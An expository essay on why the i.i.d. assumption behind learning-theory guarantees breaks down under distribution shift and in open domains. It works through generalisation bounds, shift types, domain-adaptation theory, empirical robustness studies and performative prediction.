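# Why the i.i.d. assumption fails in open domains, and the representations proposed in place of fixed-parameter models

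## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what it guarantees

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To make a spam filter, an engineer collects some hundred thousand messages, labels each one as spam or ordinary mail, and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels, instead of writing the rule herself. The rule is useful only if it also works on messages that nobody has labelled yet. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when it does. It starts from the assumption that every message, whether in the collection or in later use, is an independent draw from one unchanging probability distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for *independent and identically distributed*.

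The i.i.d. assumption fits badly in an *open domain*, a field of use whose tasks, categories and situations nobody can list before deployment. A general-purpose assistant works in an open domain, unlike a machine that sorts eggs by size. Researchers have proposed several alternatives for these domains: networks made of separable modules, models of cause and effect, knowledge kept outside the model, and models that keep changing after training. Other researchers argue that larger models and broader data are enough. None of these approaches can rely on the specific guarantees that the i.i.d. assumption provides.

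### Examples, models and errors

An *example* is an input together with its label. Seldin's (2025) textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, starts with a case in which the input is a student's average homework grade and the label is whether the student passes the final exam. A *model* is a function from inputs to predictions, and its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers in it that training adjusts. The *architecture* is the arrangement of the computation, which the designer chooses before training. In the exam case, the architecture might be "predict a pass if the average grade is above a threshold", with the threshold as the only parameter. A neural network's architecture consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and it can have billions of weights.

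A model's *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of functions it could represent with some setting of its parameters. Each function in H is a hypothesis, h. If thresholds are whole numbers from 0 to 100, H has 101 members.

A *loss* function measures how bad a mistake is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, but the right choice of loss depends on the user. In Seldin's fire-alarm example, a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs 3,000,000. The *training set* is the set of examples the algorithm uses to set the parameters, and the average loss on it is the training error. The user cares about the expected error, the average loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can observe. The average loss on a *test set*, a set of examples that played no part in choosing the model, gives an estimate of it.

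### Two conditions in one abbreviation

Independence means that, if the distribution is known, seeing some of the examples does not help predict the next one. Identical distribution means that every example comes from the same distribution. Either condition can hold without the other.

If we flip a fair coin once and write the result down a thousand times, each entry is heads with probability one half, so the entries are identically distributed. They are not independent, because the first determines all the rest. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average of the list is always 0 or 1, and a longer list does not bring it closer to one half. (An exercise in Seldin asks for a construction of this kind.) If we instead flip a coin that lands heads 20% of the time a thousand times, then one that lands heads 80% of the time another thousand times, the flips are independent but not identically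 distributed, and the average over the first thousand is a very poor guide to the second.

Dependence does not always make an average less reliable. Drawing tickets from a box without replacement makes the draws dependent, because no ticket can come out twice. Their average still approaches the average of the box at least as reliably as it would with replacement, and Seldin gives the same numerical bound for both cases.

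### The bound for a finite class

The standard approach to learning is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the hypothesis in H with the lowest training error. A poor hypothesis may fit the training set by luck, and the more hypotheses H contains, the more likely it is that one of them does. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after giving each candidate one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen.

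The argument that controls this has two steps. The first step concerns a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone looks at the data, with losses between 0 and 1. Its losses on n i.i.d. training examples are independent, and each has the expected error as its mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average differs from the expected error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

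The second step covers the whole class. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that the training set misleads about any member of H is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Call this probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the expected error differ, for every hypothesis in H at once, by at most

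√( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

Because this holds for every member, it holds for the one that empirical risk minimisation picks. The guarantee allows for a small margin and a small chance of failure, which is why theorists speak of "probably approximately correct" learning. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies this label to empirical risk minimisation.

With a million hypotheses, 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, 2|H|/δ is 40 million and its natural logarithm is about 17.5. The margin is the square root of 17.5/20,000, or about 0.03. With 95% confidence, a model that errs on 10% of its training examples will err on between 7% and 13% of new ones. The margin grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, from 0.014 for a single hypothesis fixed in advance to 0.04 for a trillion.

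Independence and identical distribution play different roles in this guarantee. Independence is used in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, which turns the sum of the deviations into a product of n exponential factors. When the draws are independent, the expected value of that product is the product of the n separate expected values. Without independence this step is not justified, and the inequality itself can fail, as the copied coin shows.

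That step doesn't require identical distribution. Hoeffding's inequality allows n different distributions, in which case it places the average loss near the average of their means. Identical distribution makes all those means the same number, and that number is the error users will meet only if new examples come from the same source. Seldin lists this requirement as a separate assumption and gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. The union bound needs none of these conditions.

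### Large networks

For modern networks, the formula is correct but gives no useful limit. A network with ten million weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2 to the power of 320 million functions. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 47, but the difference it limits can never exceed 1. Replacing the raw count with a more refined measure of class size does not solve the problem. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that bounds covering a whole class at once can be valid and still numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that the classical bounds fail to account for the success of deep learning, since large language models reach low loss on both training and test data.

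Large networks generalise to held-out data from the same source, and the finite-class bound does not explain why. Newer bounds depend on the particular hypothesis that training reached or on the behaviour of the training algorithm. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, become looser as training moves further from a preference over hypotheses that the designer fixed beforehand, so they can stay tight for a huge class if training stays close to that preference. In the form Seldin derives, these bounds also assume i.i.d. data.

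Practitioners rely far more on a narrower guarantee, which concerns the error of one finished network. On 10,000 fresh test examples, the network's test error lies within 0.014 of its expected error with 95% confidence. This holds regardless of the number of weights, because a finished network is a single hypothesis. However, nobody may have used those examples to choose the network. Seldin warns that when many research groups try their methods on one public dataset and publish the best results, they are jointly selecting on it, and he considers many popular datasets heavily overfitted for this reason. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the data on which the network will be used, and collecting more test data does not help if they come from a different one.

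### Exchangeability

A weaker condition than i.i.d. is sometimes enough. A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged. Every i.i.d. sequence has this property, but so do some sequences that are not i.i.d. *Do Finetti* (2024) gives the Pólya urn as an example. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The draws depend on each other, since drawing a red ball makes the next red likelier, but two reds and a black have probability 1/12 in any order.

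Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every item independently from it. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes the case of zeros and ones as repeated flips of a coin whose weight is itself chosen at random. The urn's draws depend on one another, but they are equivalent to flips of a coin whose weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

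*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) stresses that this result requires an infinite sequence. Suppose a box holds two tickets, one marked +1 and the other −1, and both are drawn at random. The two draws are exchangeable, but they always differ. Flipping a randomly chosen coin twice cannot reproduce this, because two flips of any coin match at least half the time.

De Finetti treated exchangeability as a judgement that the order of the items is uninformative, rather than as a physical property of the data. This makes the i.i.d. assumption easier to accept, because one need not believe that a distribution exists in the world, only that a new example might as well have been one of the old ones. If the infinite sequence of old and new examples is exchangeable, the finite-class bound still holds, because the examples are i.i.d. given the distribution drawn at the start.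 Some methods that output a set of candidate labels keep their guaranteed success rate under exchangeability alone. But a stream whose later items differ systematically from the earlier ones is not exchangeable either, so the weaker condition does not extend these guarantees to data that change in this way.

### Why some inductive bias is needed

The finite-class bound holds for every distribution, but it limits only the gap between training error and expected error, and both may be large. Achieving low expected error takes knowledge of the subject, which is needed to choose a hypothesis class that contains an accurate hypothesis but is not so rich that it can fit any data.

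Seldin describes an extreme case of poor generalization, in which a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, the training set is n random draws, and H contains every possible assignment, so some hypothesis fits the training set perfectly. The learner can only guess for the students who were not drawn, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least one quarter. The bound still holds, because it allows a gap of more than 0.8 here.

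The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises the point. In the version for supervised learning, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) traces to David Wolpert, every learner has an accuracy of exactly 50% on inputs absent from the training set, averaged over all possible two-way labelling problems. For example, suppose there are three inputs and two of them appear in training with their labels. Two of the eight possible labellings match the training data, and they give the third input different labels, so any prediction for that input is correct under exactly one of them.

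The theorem does not prove that no general-purpose learning algorithm can exist, though people often cite it as if it did. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues, the theorem's average gives every labelling equal weight, and under that weighting training data carry no evidence about unseen labels. Real problems share a good deal of structure, so across a very wide range of tasks, a learner biased toward that structure will beat one that is not.

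A learner needs an *inductive bias*, something that makes it prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, give the example of convolution, which applies the same weights at every position of an image and so builds in the expectation that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle. They also treat an inductive bias as a kind of training data in disguise, and more data can sometimes make up for a weak bias. Much of the dispute over scale is about how far data can substitute for bias in this way.

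### Where the guarantee stops

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that it gives nonzero probability. Data are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, if they come from a distribution other than the training distribution. Inputs outside the training distribution's support are the extreme case. Data can also be OOD when every input is within that support and only the frequencies of the inputs or their labels have changed.

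The training objective does not constrain a model's behaviour outside the support, as Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated with a toy language. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on strings consisting of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A string that begins "abaa" has probability zero, so a model may continue it in any way without affecting its training or test error. When given such openings, the model still made the numbers of a's and b's match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further models, which they trained with additional helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the same openings, so the behaviour depended on inductive bias rather than test loss.

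Most systems in use are *fixed-parameter models*, meaning that neither their weights nor the number of weights changes after training. Seldin connects this directly with the i.i.d. assumption. A rule that takes in no new information after training cannot adapt, so its guarantee depends on there being no need to.

Language models with fixed weights can still adapt to a task using material in their input, which is called *in-context learning*. A model given a few words with their translations into an invented language may correctly translate a new word that follows the same pattern. The function from complete input to output has not changed, but because the input now includes a small training set, this fixed function can behave much like a learner.

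### Why the assumption was worth making

We can draw conclusions about future examples from past ones only if we assume some link between them. The i.i.d. assumption is the simplest link available. Goyal and Bengio think it is too strong, but they accept that anyone who drops it must make a new assumption about how the distributions are related, or they can't say anything about a changed distribution. (Guarantees for arbitrary sequences do exist, but they promise only performance close to that of the best rule in a given set.) Under the i.i.d. assumption, the claim that a model generalises also means the same thing for translation as for image recognition and requires no understanding of either, which Reizinger and colleagues count as the assumption's main appeal.

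The i.i.d. assumption is true by construction when a polling firm or factory inspector samples at random from a fixed pool and applies the result only to that pool. In other settings it can be close enough to true. Goyal and Bengio allow that changes in distribution may seem irrelevant to recognising objects in static images. Seldin gives the examples of the weather and the outcomes of medical treatments in different patients. The weather fits the assumption imperfectly, because today's weather resembles yesterday's and climates drift, but Seldin rightly points out that it does not respond to the forecaster. By contrast, spammers respond to the filter, and drivers who follow a congestion forecast change the congestion.

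## Kinds of distribution shift

The data a model receives can also change without anyone reacting to the model, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. How much harm a shift does, and whether anyone can correct for it without new labels, depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

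### Which factor changes

Let p(x, y) be the training distribution, where x is an input and y its label, and let q(x, y) be the distribution in use. The literature calls p the *source* and q the *target*. Either one splits into two factors, in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

In the first product, p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given that input. In the second, p(y) is how often each label occurs and p(x|y) is how often each input occurs among those with that label.

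In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) gives the example of software that sorts blood cells into types. The mix of cells varies widely between patients, but the relation between a cell's chemical attributes and its type is largely stable.

In *label shift*, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with the symptom has an 8% chance of being sick if 1% of patients are sick, and a 69% chance if 20% are. So label shift usually changes p(y|x) as well, and a model trained when 1% of patients were sick would greatly underestimate the risk when 20% are.

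In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) discusses a spam filter that is trained on mail from one group of users and then used for a new user. This is a covariate shift if the new user only receives different mail, but a concept shift if she treats newsletters that everyone else wants to read as spam. Concept shift can leave p(x) unchanged, in which case no amount of unlabelled mail will reveal it.

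In *support mismatch*, some inputs have positive probability under q but zero probability under p. For example, a classifier of tissue slides may be given a type of tumour that was absent from its training set. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) studies this case together with changes among the known types.

These categories overlap. If the input fully determines the label, a change in label frequencies is also a covariate shift, because p(y|x) does not change. Support mismatch can also occur with covariate shift. The rule linking inputs to labels may be the same everywhere, but that helps little on inputs where the training data provide no evidence of what the rule is.

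### Two groups and their weights

Suppose a model errs on 2% of photographs taken by day and 30% of those taken at night. The training and test data are 95% day and 5% night, so the model's test error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If the mix in use is 50/50, the error rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, even though the model and its error rate on each group are unchanged.

As long as each input reveals its group and nothing changes within the groups, this is a covariate shift, and the original sample is enough to work out the new error. The method is *importance weighting*. If ℓ(x) is the model's expected loss on input x, then

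Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x).

The left side is the expected error in use. The right side is an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by the weight q(x)/p(x). In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526, for every member of A, and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for every member of B. A sample of 10,000 contains about 9,500 inputs from A, with 190 errors, and 500 from B, with 150 errors. The weighted errors add up to 190 × 0.526 + 150 × 10 ≈ 1,600, so the expected error under the new mix is 1,600/10,000, or 16%, calculated without any new labels.

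Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of the total weight now falls on the 500 examples from group B. This loss is commonly measured by the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the effective sample size is 100,000,000/52,600, or about 1,900. The formula depends only on the weights, and here it somewhat overstates the precision, because most of the errors fall on heavily weighted examples. The weighted average has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, the same as an unweighted average of about 900 fresh draws from the 50/50 mix.

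If the mix in use also includes a group C that was absent from the training data, with shares of 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, the first two groups contribute 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 30% = 14.4% to the error. The weight for C would be 0.10 divided by zero, and there are no examples to apply it to. The model may be right on every member of C or wrong on every one, so the total error is between 14.4% and 24.4%. More data from A and B will not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires labels from C or an assumption that ties C to the other groups.

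Label shift can be corrected the same way, with weights q(y)/p(y), provided the sample contains every label that occurs in deployment. Reweighting inputs cannot correct concept shift, because the labels in the sample are out of date.

Engineers also use importance weights during training, multiplying each example's loss by its weight to fit the model to the new mix of inputs. Whether this helps depends on the hypothesis class. If the true relation between input and output is a curve and the class contains only straight lines, the best line depends on where most of the inputs lie. Muandet and colleagues make the general point that even when p(y|x) is stable, a model that cannot represent it exactly will be sensitive to changes in p(x). If the true relation is a straight line, training on any well-spread set of inputs will find it. Similarly, a theorem in *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that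 if the model can represent p(y|x) exactly, ordinary unweighted training works under covariate shift, with an excess error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The constant multiplying 1/n is large when the training inputs carry little information about the parameters that matter in use.

### Bounds on the change in error

When the weights are unknown, theory can still limit the damage. The simplest limit uses the *total variation distance* between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. For a fixed model h and the loss that counts mistakes,

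|error under q − error under p| ≤ TV(p, q).

The bound holds because "the model errs" is itself an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the largest change in the probability of any event. In the two-group example, the event whose probability changes most is "the input comes from B", which goes from 0.05 to 0.50. The total variation distance is therefore 0.45, and the bound allows an error of up to 48.4%, three times the true 16%. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that such bounds limit how far the two accuracies can differ but predict no trend within those limits.

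Ben-David and colleagues had two objections to total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it takes account of every possible event, including those that have no bearing on the errors of the models under consideration. Their replacement, for every hypothesis h in a class H, is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the *target error*, which the user cares about. The term ε_S(h) is the *source error*, which can be estimated in the usual way from labelled training and test data.

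The term ½ d(S, T) measures the difference between source and target inputs using the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between the two fractions over all pairs in H. (d is called the HΔH-divergence, after the set of such disagreements.) If H contains two classifiers that disagree exactly on group B, this term is at least 0.45, so it need not be smaller than total variation. Its advantage is that it requires no labels. In practice, researchers estimate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, with a larger divergence when the two are easier to tell apart.

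An estimate from finite samples adds a margin of

4 √( (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ the permitted chance of failure, and V the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. With V = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs from each side, the margin is about 0.57. A million from each side brings it down to 0.07. As with the bounds for large networks under the i.i.d. assumption, the value of the formula lies more in its terms than in the numbers it gives.

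The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single hypothesis in H can achieve. Estimating it requires target labels, because it includes target error. Concept shift enters the bound through λ. Suppose the old users and a new user receive the same distribution of mail, 20% of it newsletters, but the new user calls all newsletters spam and the old users call none of them spam. Then d is zero, but any classifier must be wrong about each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so λ is at least 0.20.

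The proof uses h\*, the hypothesis that achieves λ. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

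*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ, the bound's last term, with the smaller of two quantities, the error of the source's true labelling rule on target inputs and the error of the target's rule on source inputs. Both depend on the target's labelling rule, so the need for labels remains. This matters in practice because a popular family of methods trains a network to encode source and target inputs so that they look alike. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) notes that developers of these methods often justify them as minimising two of the bound's three terms. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that bringing the inputs closer together can be insufficient when no hypothesis has a low error on both distributions.

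### What no method can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can dispense with the divergence term or the λ term if it receives labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled ones from the target. The paper considers the assumptions that the divergence between the inputs is small, that λ is small, and that the shift is a covariate shift. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for successful learning, as the bound above implies. Covariate shift with only one of them is not enough.

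The construction places points at equal intervals along a line. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target of the even-numbered points. The hypothesis class H contains the classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Two such classifiers disagree on an interval, and every interval holds almost the same share of odd points as of even points, so the divergence between source and target is close to zero. No point has different labels in the two distributions, so the covariate shift assumption also holds. But the even points may be all labelled 0 or all labelled 1, and the learner's data are the same in both cases. Any classifier it produces has error rates that sum to 1 across the two cases, so its error is at least one half in one of them. In the general theorem, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling of the target that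 gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

A variation covers the case where λ is small and the divergence is large. The unresolved points lie in a narrow interval of the line that contains very little of the source distribution and all of the target. Under either labelling, some threshold has low error on both distributions, but the learner cannot tell which one.

Source and target share no points in these examples, which could place them in group C, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the difficulty would remain even if every missing point had a tiny probability under the source, because a sample of realistic size would still miss most of them. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number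 of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often much cheaper.

The impossibility paper also shows that reweighting can increase error. Let the source be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again from 0.9 to 1. The target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, with 1 predicted below it and 0 above. This classifier is wrong on 10% of the source and predicts 0 throughout the target. With weights that match the target, the learner fits only the source points between 0.9 and 1, and predicts 1 there. If the target's labels agree with the source's, reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to 0%. If they are the opposite, it raises the error from 0% to 100%. The second case is a concept shift, so it does not refute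 importance weighting where the conditions for it hold. But the learner's data are identical in the two cases, so the engineer cannot use them to decide whether to reweight.

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the impossibility results to data with a category absent from training. Even if a perfect classifier exists in the hypothesis class H, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than chance without further assumptions. They assume that some hypothesis separates the new category perfectly from the known ones, and that the known categories stay within the support of the training data.

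Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation still often works in practice. The theorems concern the worst shift that fits the stated assumptions, and experiments are needed to find out how bad ordinary shifts are.

### How large natural shifts have proved

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that served for years as the main benchmark of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and a similar period, had crowd workers check them using the original instructions, and drew 10,000 from those that passed. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images in the same way for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten classes.

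Every model did worse on the new test images than on the old ones. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, fell from 56.5% to 44%. Sampling error cannot explain these drops, because with 10,000 images it is at most about one point. The results on these two benchmarks also give little support to Seldin's warning about overfitting from years of tuning on the same test images. If such overfitting had caused the drops, the most recent models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained less on the new images than on the old. They gained more, with each additional point on the old test set corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

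Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. This shows that a small difference in how people select pictures can produce a drop of the observed size, but it doesn't prove that such a difference caused the drop.

A rebuilt test set is a mild shift by design. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications. In one of its datasets, models are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored on the region of the world where they perform worst. In another, they identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras at locations absent from training. In a third, they look for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that contributed no training data.

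Miller and colleagues used several of these datasets in a much larger study, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy before the shift against its accuracy after, on a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line's R², the share of the variation it accounted for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as modern networks. More training data from the same source, longer training or different settings only moved a model along the line.

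The line generally lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy, but the loss is far more regular than the theoretical bounds would suggest. As a result, once someone has collected target labels and measured a few models, the next model's ordinary test accuracy is a good predictor of its accuracy after the same shift.

This regularity does not always hold. For the animal pictures, R² was 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet but only 0.54 among those trained from scratch, and the two sets followed different lines. For the tissue samples, there was no useful line. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question, to 95% on samples from the new hospital. Miller and colleagues attributed the shift largely to differences in staining and imaging. Some artificial shifts, such as added random noise,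 also broke the pattern. Artificial shifts are also a poor stand-in for natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

The correlation between models' accuracy before and after a shift can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the data are noisy and many features are irrelevant to the true label. For linear classifiers, they derived conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features under which the error after the shift must be large. A developer who finds a linear correlation on one shift therefore cannot assume that the next shift will have one.

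*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, again found that accuracies before and after a shift were correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy, but in the one family of networks examined for this purpose, their higher accuracy before the shift explained the advantage. With that accuracy held constant, model size had a modest negative correlation with accuracy after the shift (−0.36).

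*OODBench* (2026) compares how vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, fail on out-of-distribution images and on hard but ordinary ones. Across 1,000 resampled sets of hard images, the pattern of failures was nearly the same each time, with correlations above 0.9. The correlation between that pattern and the one on out-of-distribution images was −0.65. For these models and images, at least, shifted data are not simply harder data, so a test set of difficult examples from the familiar distribution would be a bad substitute for examples from a new one.

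One way to estimate accuracy without target labels is to run several trained models on the target inputs and measure how often they agree. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), this estimate had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.93 on ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories) and 0.98 on RxRx1 (microscope images of cells). The original justification for the method requires the models' confidence to match their accuracy, which it did not on either dataset, so the method's success there is an empirical finding without a proof. Rank correlation also measures only whether the estimates put the models in the right order, so it could be just as high if every model were far less accurate than estimated.

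## Open domains, where no fixed distribution covers the tasks

Every study of natural shift so far has used labelled examples already collected from the target distribution, such as new photographs or slides from a new hospital. The makers of a general-purpose assistant cannot collect examples of requests that nobody has thought of yet, which is an argument against relying on a held-out test score in such a domain.

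1. A test score bounds the error in use only if the test examples are independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet in use.
2. In an open domain, the system will meet tasks, categories and consequences that had no chance of appearing in any sample taken beforehand.
3. So in an open domain a held-out test score does not bound the error in use.

A sample can miss many categories and still support the guarantee, as long as it is drawn i.i.d. from the distribution in use, because the categories missing from a large sample are then probably rare even combined. A classical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts their total probability at about the share of the sample made up of items that are the only one of their category. If 10,000 insects from a stream include 200 that are the only one of their species, about 2% of the next insects from that stream will belong to species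 not yet seen. The estimate does not cover species that had no chance of being sampled, such as one that reaches the stream next year.

A separate problem is that Hoeffding's inequality gives no margin when nobody knows how much the worst mistake could cost, because it needs an upper limit on the loss. Even when the limit is known, the margin grows in proportion to it. In Seldin's fire-alarm case, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, 10,000 test examples leave a margin of about 41,000 kroner on the average cost per decision, or twenty times the cost of a false alarm.

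The conclusion is modest. A system may do very well in an open domain, but its test score does not guarantee that it will.

### Three universes and 54 kinds of insect

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) distinguishes three nested spaces. The *modelled universe* contains everything that a system's features and categories can represent. The *known universe* contains everything its designer knows about. The *possible universe* adds all further possibilities and presumably has no limit. In a narrow system, the modelled universe is just large enough for the task.

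Dietterich's main example is a classifier for insects that live in streams. Biologists catch the insects in a net, photograph them and count each species, because the counts indicate which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or larger groups), and the trained classifier was right about 90% of the time. But the world has about 76,000 species of freshwater insects, of which he puts 1,200 in the United States, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. Although the entomologists knew that other species existed, the classifier had no way to represent them, so it would label each one as one of its 54 taxa.

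If a classifier correctly identifies 90% of specimens from the 54 taxa it covers, its accuracy falls to 45% in a stream where half the specimens belong to other taxa, because it assigns one of the 54 taxa to every specimen. A test set drawn only from the 54 taxa cannot reveal this drop, because it contains no information about how common other taxa are.

The classifier can reject specimens that look unfamiliar, but a stricter threshold that excludes more insects from other taxa also rejects more from the taxa it knows. In a simple estimate from 2011, the rates of wrongly accepting the former and wrongly rejecting the latter were equal at 20%. In a catch of 1,000 insects, half of them from other taxa, the classifier would reject 100 that it should have counted and count 100 others under wrong names, in addition to its ordinary mistakes. Dietterich considers the classifier unusable until someone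 solves this problem.

Besides new categories, Dietterich discusses novel hazards that the designer did not foresee. Engineers who optimise a system for cost or weight tend to push the design to the edge of what is safe under known conditions, where a small change can cause a new kind of failure. Some hazards go unrecorded even when they occur. Suppose a self-driving car must keep two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car logs no problem because it kept its distance, although it would have come too close if she had stood still.

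Dietterich thinks large models trained on very broad data make the modelled universe nearly identical to the known one, although what they have learned may be unreliable. Such models would deal with most of the 76,000 species, but not with a disease that does not exist yet. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines the closed-world assumption as the condition that the test classes are the same as the training classes, and gives the example of a lung-disease model from before COVID-19.

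### Data that react to the system

Even when the list of categories is fixed, a system can change the distribution of its inputs. Goyal and Bengio point out that an agent's observations shift when it acts, when other agents act, and when it learns and so reaches new parts of its environment. For example, a robot that learns to open doors starts to see new rooms. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, note that a chatbot's earlier answers become part of the input for its later ones.

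Perdomo and colleagues gave the case of predictions a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They replace the single distribution of ordinary learning theory with a map D, where D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise is the *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

In the i.i.d. setting θ affects only the loss. Here it also affects the data.

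Suppose a road has a 30-minute delay when nobody forecasts one, and each minute of forecast delay deters enough drivers to shorten the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes matches all the data collected before release, but on the day of release the delay drops to 15 minutes. When the developers retrain on that result and forecast 15 minutes, the delay rises to 22.5. Further retraining brings the forecast to 20 minutes, which is accurate. If each forecast minute instead removes a full minute of delay, retraining never settles. A forecast of 30 minutes eliminates the delay, so the retrained model forecasts none, and the delay returns to 30 minutes.

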